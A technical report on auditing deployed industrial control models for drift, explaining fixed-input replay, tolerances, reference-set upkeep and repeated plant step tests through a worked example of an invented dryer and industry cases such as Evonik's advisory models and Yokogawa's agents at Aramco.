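# Auditing deployed industrial control models for drift: fixed-input replay and operator compensation

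## What a control model does in a plant, and what can change after it is installed

A control model is a computer model in production use whose output sets or recommends operating values for a physical process, such as the air temperature in a dryer or the steam flow to a distillation column. Engineers build these models from physical equations, plant data or both, and check them before they go into service. After that, the model usually stays the same while the plant changes. Drift is a change in the software, sensors, plant or operating conditions since commissioning that makes the model's output less suitable.

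Drift can be hard for auditors to detect because product quality can stay good while the control model gets worse. Automatic feedback from measurements may correct for the model's error, or people may change settings, limits or inputs to make up for it, which is called operator compensation. Auditors can also check the model by fixed-input replay, in which they run stored inputs through the deployed software at intervals and compare the outputs with stored ones. The outputs may match exactly even though the plant has changed and the model no longer fits it.

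### The control loop

This report uses an invented dryer as an illustration, here and in later sections. Wet material enters the dryer, hot air dries it, and the product leaves. The target moisture for the product is 10%, and this target value is called the setpoint. The product's actual moisture is the measured variable. The action is the air temperature, which the controller can change. A delivery of material that is wetter than usual is a disturbance, because it changes the product's moisture even though nobody changed a setting.

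The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the hardware. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller uses its algorithm and setpoints to compute commands for actuators such as valves and motors, which act on the process. Operators follow this on screens, called the human-machine interface, where they can also change the setpoints and the controller's parameters.

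Control loops often nest, with one loop supplying the setpoint for another, and many control models run in the upper loop. In the dryer, the model might output a setpoint of 180 °C, and a simple temperature controller in the lower loop then adjusts the burner valve until the air reaches it. The lower loop can hold the air at 180 °C even when that is the wrong temperature. A chart showing the air temperature at its setpoint is therefore evidence that the burner and its controller work, but little evidence that the model chose the right setpoint.

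NIST distinguishes three configurations for a control system. In open loop, established settings control the output. In closed loop, the system measures the output and uses it to adjust the input, which keeps the process on its objective. In manual mode, people control the system completely.

An operator who distrusts a recommended dryer temperature of 180 °C can switch the dryer to manual and enter another number. The operator can also leave it in automatic and either narrow a limit or enter a correction that stays in force, called a standing bias. The plant's records will then show automatic mode throughout, even though the operator has intervened. It is therefore useful to distinguish the recommended action, which is the setting the control model outputs, from the applied action, which is the setting the plant receives after limits and operator changes.

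### Kinds of control model

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model to predict the plant's response and chooses the best sequence of actions within limits. The controller usually carries out only the first action, takes fresh measurements and solves the problem again, so each round can correct some of the previous round's error. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), a study of chemical plants, describes nonlinear MPC as one of the more established methods. Nonlinear MPC requires someone to build a detailed model suited to control.

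A learned policy takes the state of the plant as input and returns an action directly. Engineers commonly produce one by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts itself according to a numerical reward. Few plant managers would allow this trial and error on a live reactor, so training usually takes place in simulation. According to the same 2025 study, however, detailed dynamic models of chemical processes are often so complex that generating large amounts of training data from them is computationally infeasible. The study proposes using reinforcement learning to tune the plant's existing operation recipe, rather than for free-form control. The recipe is a series of ramps and holds that each last until some condition is met, and the study tests this approach on a simulated industrial polymerization reactor.

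An auditor can compare MPC's forecast with what the plant then did. A learned policy may not allow this comparison, because it can be just a rule that turns readings into settings, with no explicit forecast.

A plant may also use a soft sensor, a model that estimates a quality the plant cannot measure continuously. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (Zong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of mineral thickening, where a soft sensor estimates the concentration of the slurry leaving the tank. A soft sensor does not move valves itself, but if a controller acts on its estimate, an error in the estimate becomes an error in the setting. The paper notes that biased estimates can also affect alarms and production scheduling. Correcting the model with new samples, laboratory analysis and retraining may take hours or days, during which the plant continues to use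 the biased estimates.

### Advising an operator and acting directly

Evonik Oxeno, the part of the German chemical company Evonik that processes hydrocarbons with four carbon atoms (C4), has control models at its sites in Marl and Antwerp that only advise. Their recommendations appear on a dashboard, and the operator decides whether to follow them. According to Evonik, engineers on the project, called COMPAS, first wrote a conventional simulation from physical models and measured material data, and validated it against operating data. They then simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained fast models to reproduce the results. Calculating a recommendation used to take hours and now takes seconds. One use is separating 1-butene from very similar molecules, which takes a lot of energy. Plants of this kind often run with a safety margin on quality, and the models are used to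 find an operating point that needs less steam while the product still meets its specification.

Evonik reports that specific steam consumption (steam per unit of product) fell by around 6% in the first applications and CO₂ emissions by more than 8.8%. The trade magazine Chemical Processing, drawing on a paper by Evonik's researchers, reports more cautiously that the dashboard's introduction in late 2024 "was associated with" an average 6% reduction in daily steam consumption, with the product inside its limits. Daily steam consumption is a different measure from steam per unit of product because it also falls when a plant makes less. A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the effect of the models from that of the people who choose which recommendations to follow. The 6% reduction may well be real, but it does not measure how accurate the models are.

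According to Chemical Processing, Evonik is also developing a way to send the models' results to the plant control systems automatically. Depending on the design, this could remove the step where a person now stops bad advice from reaching the column.

At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, learned policies already control part of the process directly. Yokogawa (2025), the Japanese automation company that supplied them, calls them autonomous control agents. They run the acid gas removal unit, where an amine solvent strips acidic gases out of the natural gas. Yokogawa built a simulator of the plant, trained the agents on it by reinforcement learning and evaluated them, then connected them to the plant's existing control system to keep its safety functions. In October 2025 the company reported initial results of 10–15% less amine and steam, around 5% less power, steadier operation and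 a significant decrease in manual intervention, with a detailed evaluation still under way. These figures are preliminary and come from the supplier. Manual intervention is also a measure of what operators did, so it could have fallen because the agents chose good settings or because operators had stopped checking them.

The project's agents were trained by reinforcement learning on a simulator, which is itself a model of the plant. If the plant stops behaving like the simulator, the agents' policy is based on a wrong model, just as an MPC controller's decisions are when its model is outdated. Engineers call the gap between the plant's actual response and the model's prediction plant-model mismatch. Engineer Live's *AI agency*, a trade-press account of the same project, presents the agents as an advance on MPC because they derive their strategies "without predefined models". That is true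 in a narrow sense but misleading for an auditor, because the agents are still subject to this mismatch. Yokogawa itself claims only that such agents can handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent".

Evonik and Imubit (2026) announced a separate pilot in Singapore, in which models from Imubit, a software company, will give operators and engineers information "in an open-loop format", meaning that the software gives advice but does not change any settings itself. In the control engineer's sense, the loop may still be closed by the operator, who reads the advice, changes a setting, looks at the result and changes the setting again. An advisory system is therefore no less prone to hidden compensation than an automatic one, and if anything more prone, because human correction is part of its design.

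### Five things that can change

The software can change even if nobody retrains the model. It includes the model file, the code that scales the model's inputs, the limits on its outputs and the libraries it depends on, and a change to any of these can alter the outputs. Zong and colleagues explain that sites freeze a model after validation because changing its parameters invalidates the certification. But NIST advises operators to install security patches promptly after testing them, and it lists modified software or configuration settings among the incidents an industrial system may face.

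The sensors can change. Zong and colleagues distinguish a fixed offset, as when a sensor's zero point shifts, from a proportional distortion, where the error grows with the reading. In both cases the model computes correctly from a false input. The drifted sensor may also be the one everybody uses to judge the product, in which case its readings won't reveal the error.

The plant can change as heat exchangers foul, catalysts age, and replacement valves behave a little differently from the originals. The same setting may then bring the plant to a different steady state, or to the same one more slowly. Zong and colleagues put speed of response in a separate category, which makes sense for MPC because a controller that plans a sequence of actions depends on getting the timing right.

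A plant's operating range can change even if the equipment and the model do not. A new feedstock, higher throughput or a hot summer can take the plant into conditions that the model's data never covered. The mismatch between model and plant may have existed from the first day, but had no effect because the plant had not yet run in those conditions. One reason Evonik gives for training on simulations is that historical records capture only a fraction of the states a plant can be in.

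Finally, the objective can change. Energy may become more expensive, or a customer may want a drier product. Evonik and Imubit describe balancing throughput, yield, stability and energy cost, and the right balance depends on prices and contracts as well as chemistry. A model can predict the plant's behavior exactly and still recommend the wrong setting because it is optimizing for last year's priorities. Strictly, this is not drift, because the software, sensors, plant and operating conditions have not changed. But it can look like drift in the control room, because operators keep changing the settings the model recommends.

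### How a frozen model goes wrong

Four of these five changes leave the software exactly as it was. Hammond, Soderstrom and colleagues (2025), in *Staying Alive*, set out the general argument for the case of a slowly changing plant. Let *x* stand for the state of the plant (its temperatures and compositions, say), *u* for the known inputs, and *p* for the physical properties that govern its behaviour. The state then evolves as

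*dx/dt = f(x, u, p)*

The properties *p* also change, but far more slowly than *x*, and plants often do not measure them. Even if every input *u* stays constant, *x* will change as *p* changes.

A neural network fitted to plant data tends to miss this. According to Hammond and colleagues, the data may span too short a time for *p* to have changed much, and measurement noise may hide whatever change there was. So the network learns how the plant behaves at roughly one value of *p*. As *p* moves away from that value, the residual (the measured result minus the model's prediction) tends to grow, even though the numbers inside the network haven't changed.

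The paper illustrates the point with a toy system in which *dx/dt* = −*px* + 1 + *u*, the input *u* falls steadily, and *p* moves towards *x* at a hundredth of the gap per unit of time. A model that keeps *p* at its starting value of 1 departs from the true path, while one that receives the current value of *p* every 25 time units stays much closer to it. This is a simulation of two equations, and the argument assumes gradual drift that leaves the structure of the process intact. It does not cover changes such as a rerouted pipe or a new burner, which could also make a fixed model inaccurate.

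Jourdan (2024), in *Addressing Concept Drift in Machine Learning-Based Monitoring of Manufacturing Processes*, studied models that monitor real machines without controlling them. He describes a training dataset as a snapshot of the process, and in one case he found drift caused by the ageing of a milling machine's components between runs. He also warns that the resulting loss of accuracy is not obvious to operators. With a control model, operators may likewise not know that the model has become inaccurate, but they can see wet product and will respond to it.

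### The dryer in numbers

In the illustration, the feed contains 30% moisture and the dryer follows a straight line:

product moisture (%) = 30 − *g*(*T* − 80)

*T* is the air temperature in °C, and *g* is the number of percentage points of moisture that the dryer removes for each degree above 80 °C. Real dryers are more complicated than this. At commissioning, *g* is 0.20. The control model uses the same equation and value of *g*, reads the feed moisture from a sensor, and solves for the temperature that gives 10% moisture. If the feed moisture is 30%, the dryer has to remove 20 points, which takes 20 / 0.20 = 100 degrees above 80 °C, so the model recommends 180 °C.

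Then deposits build up on the heating surfaces and *g* falls to 0.19. The model still uses 0.20 and the feed is still at 30%, so the model still recommends 180 °C, but the product now comes out at 30 − 0.19 × 100 = 11.0%. An operator sees the laboratory result and raises the temperature to 185.3 °C, which brings the product back to 10%. Product quality is then on target, and replaying the old input through the software still gives 180 °C, so neither check reveals that *g* has fallen.

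Other causes can lead an operator to make nearly the same correction. Suppose the dryer is clean but the feed sensor reads 29% moisture when the true figure is 30%. The model then calculates that the dryer must remove 19 points and recommends 175 °C, the product comes out at 11.0%, and the operator adds 5 °C. Or suppose the dryer and sensor both work correctly, but the plant's target is now 9% moisture and the model still uses 10%.

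| Illustration | Recommended action | Product moisture at that setting | Setting the plant needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| As commissioned | 180 °C | 10.0% | 180 °C |
| Fouling, *g* = 0.19 | 180 °C | 11.0% | 185.3 °C |
| Feed sensor reads 1 point low | 175 °C | 11.0% | 180 °C |
| Target lowered to 9% | 180 °C | 10.0% | 185 °C |

A shift log with the entry "added about 5 °C" would fit the fouled dryer, the faulty sensor and the new target equally well.

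## Re-running stored inputs through the deployed software

A fourth explanation for the log entry "added about 5 °C" is that the software changed. Suppose an update changes the dryer model's *g* from 0.20 to 0.2105. The model now recommends 175 °C for feed at 30% moisture, the product comes out at 11.0% moisture, and the operator adds 5 °C. Fixed-input replay would detect the change in minutes. The auditor gives the software the stored input of 30%, gets 175 °C back, and compares it with the reference output, the 180 °C that the same input produced at commissioning.

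A replay has six steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs and store them, keeping their time order where it matters.
2. At commissioning, run each input several times and store its reference output with a tolerance.
3. At each audit, copy the software and its settings from the production machine to a place where the copy cannot write to the plant.
4. Record the version of everything copied, including the model file, the code that prepares its inputs, the limits and the libraries.
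5. Reset the copy's internal memory to a stored starting state.
6. Run the inputs and compare each output with its own reference output.

Each replay needs a fresh copy of the software from the production machine. A copy archived at commissioning will keep returning the commissioning outputs even if the software in the control room has changed.

The copy used for replay must also be unable to act on the plant. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system for replaying the runs of AI agents. In its default mode, the system takes all the language model's responses from stored records, but the program's calls to outside tools still reach the live environment. A replayed dryer controller with the same gap could send a temperature meant for wet feed to a dryer full of nearly dry material. Removing the copy's network route to the plant, or its permission to write, prevents this.

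Auditors can use hashes for the version record. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice it changes whenever the file does. The replay is still necessary when the hashes match, because a setting may be stored in a database that nobody hashed. If a hash has changed, only a replay will show whether the outputs changed too.

### Choosing the inputs

Most of the set should be ordinary operating states, since a change there affects the most product. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a small, frozen set of cases that covers core workflows and past failures. It also recommends re-running the set automatically whenever the model version or certain other components change. The paper is about language-model software, but both recommendations suit a control model.

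The set also needs inputs that reach the operating limits. In the illustration, suppose the software caps its output at 200 °C, which the dryer formula reaches at 34% feed moisture. A stored input of 36% should then return 200 °C, although the formula alone gives 210 °C. If someone later lowers the cap to 190 °C, replay will detect the change with the 36% input but not with the 30% input.

A few inputs should lie outside the range for which engineers built the model. The US EPA's *Performance Specification 16* (2017), which covers software that predicts a plant's emissions from process data, calls this range the operating envelope. EPA does not accept emission data that the software generates from inputs outside it. For a control model, replaying such inputs can check that the software responds as its designers intended, such as by holding the last setting or raising an alarm. Inputs from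 past faults, such as a frozen sensor or a broken cable that gives a reading of zero, test the same responses.

Some software changes affect the output only when the input varies over time. Suppose the dryer software smooths the feed reading by moving its stored value a fifth of the way towards each new measurement. When the feed jumps from 25% to 30%, the smoothed value goes to 26.0%, 26.8% and 27.4%, and the recommended temperature rises from 155 °C to 160, 164 and 167 °C. If someone changes the fraction to a tenth, the first three temperatures become 157.5, 159.8 and 161.8 °C. A steady input of 30% gives 180 °C with either fraction, so a test set containing only steady inputs would not reveal the change.

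Large sets can be slow to run, especially if they contain long sequences for an MPC controller. *RiskBlend* (2026) ranks test inputs by how likely they are to expose a fault in a new model version. Its evaluation used socioeconomic, healthcare and finance data with five kinds of classifier, so it is unclear how well the ranking would work for a controller. For something as small as the dryer model, running every input is easier than ranking them.

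### Resetting the software's memory

The same input can produce different outputs if the software retains data from earlier inputs. If the dryer's smoothing filter still holds 25% when the replay of a steady 30% begins, the first output will be 160 °C and the test will fail even if the software hasn't changed. *PLCWorld* (2026), a benchmark for computer-written controller programs on simulated plants, avoids this problem by resetting both the program's memory and the simulated plant before each of 473 test cases.

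Timing also matters, because a controller's output can lag behind its inputs. Many plants run their control logic on industrial computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs). *Can Pairwise Testing Perform Comparably to Manually Handcrafted Testing* (2017) describes a PLC as repeatedly reading its inputs, computing and updating its outputs, with timers that can delay an output. In *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025), a case study from the research centres CERN and GSI, engineers tested a controller function in a simulator by setting its inputs by hand. In one test they had to wait two cycles for the function's error signal to come on, so an auditor who read the output after one cycle would have recorded the wrong answer.

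The same engineers could not set safety inputs directly in the simulator, so they connected the function to substitute variables. Workarounds like this are reasonable, but they make the tested program slightly different from the installed one. The auditor should record the workaround and repeat it exactly at the next replay.

Resetting also discards the running correction that an MPC controller often keeps for the gap between its predictions and the measurements. This correction may be large in a fouled plant. The auditor should save its live value before the reset, because it is evidence of plant-model mismatch that the replay cannot provide.

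### Where the stored values enter

Software converts the electrical signal from the dryer's feed sensor into a moisture percentage and smooths it before passing it to the control model. Stored values can enter before or after this preprocessing, but the replay tests the preprocessing only if they enter before it.

Suppose the sensor sends a current between 4 and 20 milliamps (mA), where 4 mA means 0% moisture and 20 mA means 50%. Feed at 30% moisture produces 13.6 mA. Someone mistakenly changes the top of the range in the software to 60%. The software now reads 13.6 mA as 36% and returns its maximum of 200 °C, which dries the product to 6%. A replay that starts from the stored 13.6 mA returns 200 °C and correctly fails, but one that gives the model the stored 30% directly returns 180 °C and passes despite the error.

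Google recommends that developers check prepared data separately from raw data because the two can be very different. An auditor can do the same by running one replay from the raw signals and another at the model's input. If the first fails and the second passes, the fault lies in the preprocessing.

A replay from raw signals can also fail after a legitimate change. If the plant fits a new sensor whose range really is 0–60%, feed at 30% will produce a 12 mA signal, and the stored 13.6 mA will no longer represent 30%. The auditor then has to convert the stored signals to the new range and record the conversion.

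Some inputs may not be recorded. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a replay tool for language-model agents in which developers mark the points where the program receives outside information, and the tool supplies recorded values there. If they fail to mark a call whose result can vary, it runs live during the replay. Similarly, if a plant's dryer software also reads the outdoor temperature from a live sensor, a replay in January could differ from one in July even though nobody had changed the code.

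### Setting the tolerance

The same software can give slightly different outputs for the same inputs. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the steps can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Software that divides a sum among several processors may add the parts in a different order each time. Model predictive control can vary more, because its solver stops when the answer is good enough or time runs out. On a busy machine, the solver may complete fewer steps before the deadline.

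The dryer formula needs no solver and should repeat exactly. If a solver did find the temperature, 20 runs at commissioning might give results between 179.96 and 180.03 °C. That range is too narrow to use as the tolerance. If all runs vary independently and in the same way, the chance that the next one falls outside the range of the previous *n* is 2/(*n* + 1), or about 9.5% for 20 runs. With 50 inputs in the reference set, the auditor would get nearly five false alarms per replay on average. A tolerance of ±0.1 °C leaves some margin. The commissioning runs should include restarts, a heavily loaded machine and the standby server, since 20 runs in a row on an idle machine will probably understate the variation.

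The process sets an upper bound on the tolerance. Each degree changes the product's moisture by 0.20 points, so if a change of 0.1 points matters, the tolerance must not exceed 0.5 °C. The US Bureau of Land Management (BLM, 2022) uses similar reasoning for oil measurement. It models how sensitive the reported volume is to each component of a measuring system, then derives the largest permissible error for that component.

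In the dryer example, a difference between 0.1 and 0.5 °C falls in this gap. It suggests that the software has changed, but not by enough to matter for the product at that input. Someone should find out why, but the dryer can keep running. Calibration engineers also use a middle verdict, for a different reason. Fluid Handling Pro's *Calibrating Gas Custody Transfer Flow Computers* describes guardbanding, which tightens the test limits to reduce the risk of accepting a faulty device and adds "indeterminate" to pass and fail.

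No numerical tolerance works well when an MPC controller has two plans with nearly equal objective values. A rounding difference can make the solver switch plans, which causes a jump in the recommended action. A tolerance wide enough to allow that jump would also hide real faults. A better test is to compare the plans' predicted objective values and check that both plans stay within the limits.

Auditors should avoid averaging the results. If one input now returns 2 °C too much and another 2 °C too little, the average difference is zero. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) found similar masking in tests of learned world models (models that predict how a situation will develop). After two revisions of the testing software, comparing results item by item exposed changes that overall accuracy had concealed, including 43 regressions (cases that had got worse) that another common check missed.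 Because these revisions were to the testing software, the auditor should also record the version of the replay tool.

### What a replay catches, and the fouled dryer

The table shows how replay handles several changes to the dryer, using a stored feed moisture of 30%.

| Change (illustration) | Replay at the model's input | Replay from the raw signal |
|---|---|---|
| Update overwrites *g* with 0.2105 | 175 °C, fails | 175 °C, fails |
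| Sensor range wrongly set to 0–60% in the software | 180 °C, passes | 200 °C, fails |
| Output cap lowered to 190 °C | 180 °C, passes (the 36% input fails) | 180 °C, passes (the 36% input fails) |
| Fouling, true *g* falls to 0.19 | 180 °C, passes | 180 °C, passes |
| Feed sensor reads 1 point low | 180 °C, passes | 180 °C, passes |
| Plant lowers its target to 9%, model keeps 10% | 180 °C, passes | 180 °C, passes |

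Replay can also catch an unannounced supplier update, or a new library version that treats missing values differently. It can reveal unintended online learning too. If someone leaves the training function on after commissioning, the outputs may move a little further at each replay while the software's version number stays the same.

The fouled dryer passes because the replay runs only a formula that still uses *g* = 0.20, and the dryer's physical condition has no effect on the result.

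Replay can pass while the plant makes wet product, because it doesn't test whether the recommendation is right. Of the auditor's four explanations for the operator's extra 5 °C, a pass rules out only the software, at least for the inputs and settings in the set. Checking the other three, the plant, the sensor and the target, requires tests on the real plant and other evidence. Replay takes little effort and doesn't interrupt production, so it makes sense to run it before anyone opens the dryer to look for deposits. Recording a pass as "model verified" is harmful because it implies that the recommendation has been tested.

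Replay could point to the fouling if the operator entered the extra 5.3 °C as a standing bias and the copied software includes that bias. The final output will then be 185.3 °C, so the replay fails and the auditor finds the operator's correction. If the auditor reads the output before the bias is applied, the result is 180 °C and the correction stays hidden, so it helps to record both outputs.

### Models that are supposed to adapt

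This section has so far treated a changed output as a sign that something is wrong. This is a fair assumption for a model that nobody intends to change. PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates, has draft rules for medicine manufacturing on its site, known as Annex 22. They cover only models that do not learn during use and that return identical outputs for identical inputs. Under the draft, models that keep learning should not be used in critical manufacturing applications.

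ISPE, an industry association, objects that this would restrict innovation and wants companies to be able to use adaptive models in critical applications if they evaluate them rigorously. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, the European Medicines Agency is reassessing the exclusion and scheduled an expert workshop on the guidance for 30 June and 1 July 2026. The draft was not yet in force in August 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026).

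A changed replay output shows that an adaptive model has learned something, but not whether what it learned is correct. Suppose the dryer model re-estimates *g* from the laboratory's moisture results. After fouling, its estimate settles at 0.19 and the replay of 30% feed returns 185.3 °C, a correct change of 5.3 °C from the reference.

Suppose instead that the dryer is clean but the feed sensor reads 1 point low. The adaptive model receives a feed moisture of 29% and adjusts *g* until the product comes out at 10%, which happens at 180 °C. The model calculates that 100 degrees of heating removed 19 points of moisture, so *g* again settles at 0.19. The replay at the model's input returns 185.3 °C, as it did for the fouled dryer. The sensor error is now built into *g*, which is supposed to describe the dryer. If the plant then repairs the sensor, the model will recommend 185.3 °C for a clean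 dryer and overdry the product until *g* readjusts.

An auditor can still get useful results from an adaptive model by separating the code from what the model has learned. Running the current code with the parameters stored at commissioning should reproduce the reference outputs. If it doesn't, the likely cause is the code or its settings. The auditor can also run the code with today's parameters to see how much the model has changed, and compare the result with a range that engineers agreed in advance. For example, if *g* may vary between 0.17 and 0.21, the output for 30% feed should stay between 175.2 and 197.6 °C. The auditor can also replay the learning by starting from stored parameters, feeding in a stored month of data and checking that the model arrives at the same new parameters as before.

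Replay is easier for plants that retrain a model only occasionally. They can treat each retrained model as a new version, explain how its outputs differ from the old ones, and store its outputs as the new reference once they approve it.

### Keeping the reference set current

Replacing the reference outputs after each update can hide gradual drift. Suppose five successive updates each raise the dryer's recommendation by 0.08 °C, and the plant stores new reference outputs every time. With a tolerance of 0.1 °C, every replay passes, even though the total change is 0.4 °C. Google's *Production ML systems* warns about slow degradation and recommends testing a new version against both the previous one and a fixed threshold. For a control model, this means keeping the original commissioning outputs and comparing each replay with them as well.

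The inputs can go out of date too. If the plant starts to dry a wetter material, the old set may contain nothing like it. Google advises updating a validation set that no longer resembles live data. An auditor should add new inputs but keep the old ones, which are needed for the comparison with commissioning. The reference output for an added input comes from the software running when the input is added, so it can only be used to detect later changes.

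Any edit to the set of stored inputs should be detectable. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for testing successive versions of text classifiers, stores its test cases with a file of hashes and reuses the same cases for every version. It also logs which inputs it rejected and why, which would help a later auditor understand gaps in the set.

### Reviews of monitoring, and the lack of a field case

Two large reviews of how companies monitor machine-learning systems contain almost nothing about this kind of test. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) covers 136 studies, but its tables of monitoring techniques do not include re-running a fixed set of inputs. Most of the performance monitoring it describes compares predictions with true outcomes. When outcomes are missing, some systems compare the model with a second one running alongside it, but they do so on live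 data. The review lists only five studies that monitor reinforcement learning, the method used to train the learned policies in some plants.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) covers 94 sources, 57 of them from outside the academic literature. Its list of techniques also omits replay. It uses the term "reference dataset" for a snapshot of earlier data that is compared with current data, usually to see whether the distribution has shifted. The review cautions that a stable distribution does not guarantee a correct model.

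These gaps don't show that companies never replay stored inputs. Both reviews define monitoring as collecting and analyzing data from a running system, so a replay on an isolated copy would count as testing and could easily fall outside their scope. The 2026 review does show that the evidence for monitoring in general is limited. Of the 78 sources that present an approach or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate it in live production. The problem its sources report most often is identifying which component caused a fault. Replay may help because it tests the software separately from the plant.

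There appears to be no published field case of a plant replaying stored inputs through a working control model at intervals and reporting the results. The closest examples test other kinds of plant software or use a different method. *Algorithmic Accuracy*, a manual from PLC Shift, which sells the software it covers, describes comparing the software's gas-flow calculations with a reference implementation on generated test cases. This comparison checks whether the code was correct to begin with.

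*Verifying Correctness of PLC Software during System Evolution using Model Containment Approach* (2025) deals more directly with changed software. Its tool tries to prove mathematically that an upgraded controller program preserves the old one's behaviour. Such a proof would also cover inputs that are not in any stored set. In a controlled field trial with PLC experts, the tool was about ten times faster than manual testing, by a rough comparison. It confirmed nearly 90% of the upgrade cases, but it can raise false alarms that engineers have to investigate by hand. The tool compares two versions of conventional control code at the time of an upgrade, so the trial did not measure how often replay would catch an unannounced change in a learned model.

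## Repeating known tests on the plant and its sensors

A physical reference test can detect the dryer's fouling, which fixed-input replay cannot. The auditor repeats a known sample, setting or step change on the real plant and compares the response with an earlier one. The test has four main versions.

| Test | What stays the same | What the auditor measures | What else can change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
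| Known sample in an instrument | The sample's true value and its position in the instrument | The instrument's reading | The sample dries out or ages |
| Return to a fixed operating point | Settings, throughput and feed | The result once the plant has settled | The feed differs from its sensor reading, or another sensor has drifted |
| Repeated step change | The starting point and the size of the step | How far and how fast the result moves | The feed changes during the test, or a controller counteracts the step |
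| Repeated reference batch | Recipe, load and type of material | Final quality, duration and energy use | The material varies, or the equipment is still warm from the previous batch |

A reference batch suits equipment that processes one load at a time, such as many timber kilns. No batch repeats exactly, because each stack of timber can be used only once and the next stack is different wood. The test is also expensive, since drying takes a lot of time and energy and greatly affects the timber's quality, according to *Timber drying* by the Swedish research institute RISE. If the control model runs the batch, the auditor should compare the temperatures it used as well as the final moisture, because corrections during drying can bring the moisture back to target.

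### Holding the dryer at 180 °C

In the illustration, the auditor waits until the feed sensor shows 30%, holds the air at 180 °C and lets the dryer settle. The control model must not change the setting during the test, but the simple controller that keeps the air at 180 °C stays on. At commissioning, this test gave product at 10.0% moisture, and the fouled dryer gives 11.0%. If the averaged readings have a standard deviation (a measure of their scatter) of 0.1 points, the shift is ten times as large, so one test is enough to detect it.

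The cause could still be something other than fouling. A clean dryer would give the same 11.0% reading if the feed were at 31% while its sensor showed 30%, if the product sensor read 1 point high, or if the air were at 175 °C while its thermometer showed 180 °C.

Changes in feed can be large enough to affect a repeated test. RISE's *Measurement of wood moisture content in a continuous timber kiln* reports thermal camera data from a Swedish timber company. The data showed dry timber in the kiln at the end of August, after the summer break, and wetter, more variable timber in early September. An auditor who repeated the same kiln setting at both times could have mistaken the change in the wood for a change in the kiln.

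Laboratory samples can rule out several of these explanations. If they confirm that the dryer's feed is at 30% and its product at 11%, and a second thermometer confirms the air temperature, the auditor can calculate *g* directly as (30 − 11) / (180 − 80) = 0.19. This assumes that the dryer still follows the straight line from 80 °C and that the samples represent the material passing through.

### What a step test measures

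A step test can work even if the auditor doesn't know the true feed moisture, provided it stays constant. The auditor lets the dryer settle at 180 °C, raises the setting to 190 °C in one move and records the product moisture until it settles again.

Engineers often describe the response with three numbers. The gain is the final change in the result divided by the change in the setting. The dead time is how long the result takes to start moving, and the time constant is how long it then takes to complete about 63% of its change. For gain *K*, dead time *L* and time constant *τ*, a step of size Δ*u* has changed the result at time *t* (once *t* exceeds *L*) by

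*K* Δ*u* (1 − e^(−(*t* − *L*)/*τ*))

Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues explain in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (2015) why this simple model is common in MPC even though it leaves some plant-model mismatch. The person maintaining an MPC system is often not a control specialist, but can still judge whether a gain, a delay and a time constant are plausible.

The dryer's 10 °C step lowers product moisture by 2.0 points before fouling and by 1.9 points after. The next table compares this result with the other explanations.

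| Illustration | Reading at 180 °C | Reading at 190 °C | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| As commissioned | 10.0% | 8.0% | 2.0 points |
| Fouling, *g* = 0.19 | 11.0% | 9.1% | 1.9 points |
| Feed really at 31%, sensor shows 30% | 11.0% | 9.0% | 2.0 points |
| Product sensor reads 1 point high | 11.0% | 9.0% | 2.0 points |
| Air thermometer reads 5 °C high | 11.0% | 9.0% | 2.0 points |
| Product sensor reads 5% too low in proportion | 9.5% | 7.6% | 1.9 points |

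A constant error adds the same amount to both readings, so it cancels when the auditor subtracts one from the other. A proportional error does not cancel, and in the last row it makes a clean dryer appear to respond like a fouled one. The auditor can detect the proportional error here from the reading of 9.5% at 180 °C, but only if there is no constant error as well.

Reading too early has a similar effect. If the dryer has a dead time of 5 minutes and a time constant of 20 minutes, a clean dryer will have completed 95% of its change, or 1.9 points, after 65 minutes. The auditor would need to wait about 105 minutes to see more than 99% of the change.

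The right waiting time can differ a lot between variables in the same plant. In *Narrow and Deep* (2026), language-model agents changed setpoints on a real plant that conditions the air in a chamber. The dew point entered its target band 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command in all eight runs. The temperature took 57 to 65 minutes in four of six runs and missed its band in the other two. These times depend partly on how the agents chose their commands, so they are not time constants, but a 20-minute wait would have been too short for the temperature.

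The feed can also change between the two readings. If it becomes 0.1 points wetter while a clean dryer responds to the step up, the response shrinks from 2.0 to 1.9 points. If it becomes another 0.1 points wetter during the step back down, the response grows to 2.1 points. Averaging the steps up and down therefore cancels a steady trend, but not a sudden change of material.

Each test should start from the same operating point as the earlier one, because a plant's gain may vary with its operating conditions. Forbes and colleagues give the example of paper machines, where engineers can group paper grades by weight and identify a separate model for each group. A smaller response on heavy paper than on light paper may therefore be due to the paper's weight rather than to ageing.

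### How many steps the fouling requires

The fouling changes the step response by only 0.1 points, compared with 1.0 points in the fixed-setting test. The loss of 0.01 in *g* applies to every degree above 80 °C, so its effect is ten times as large over the full 100 degrees as over a 10-degree step.

The scatter is also larger, because each response is the difference between two readings. If both have a standard deviation of 0.1, the response has one of about 0.14. With a 5% risk of false alarm, a single step would detect the fouling only about 11% of the time. The chance of detecting a real change is called the test's power, and auditors often aim for 80%. The number of steps they need is

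*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1² + 0.1²) / 0.1² ≈ 15.7

or 16 in practice. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution, for a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power. The formula also assumes that each step has its own two readings, with independent errors, and that the auditor knows the original response of 2.0 points exactly. If that figure came from only 16 steps at commissioning, 16 new steps would give a power of about 52%. An auditor who runs one or two steps and finds "no significant change" has therefore learned very little about whether the dryer is fouled.

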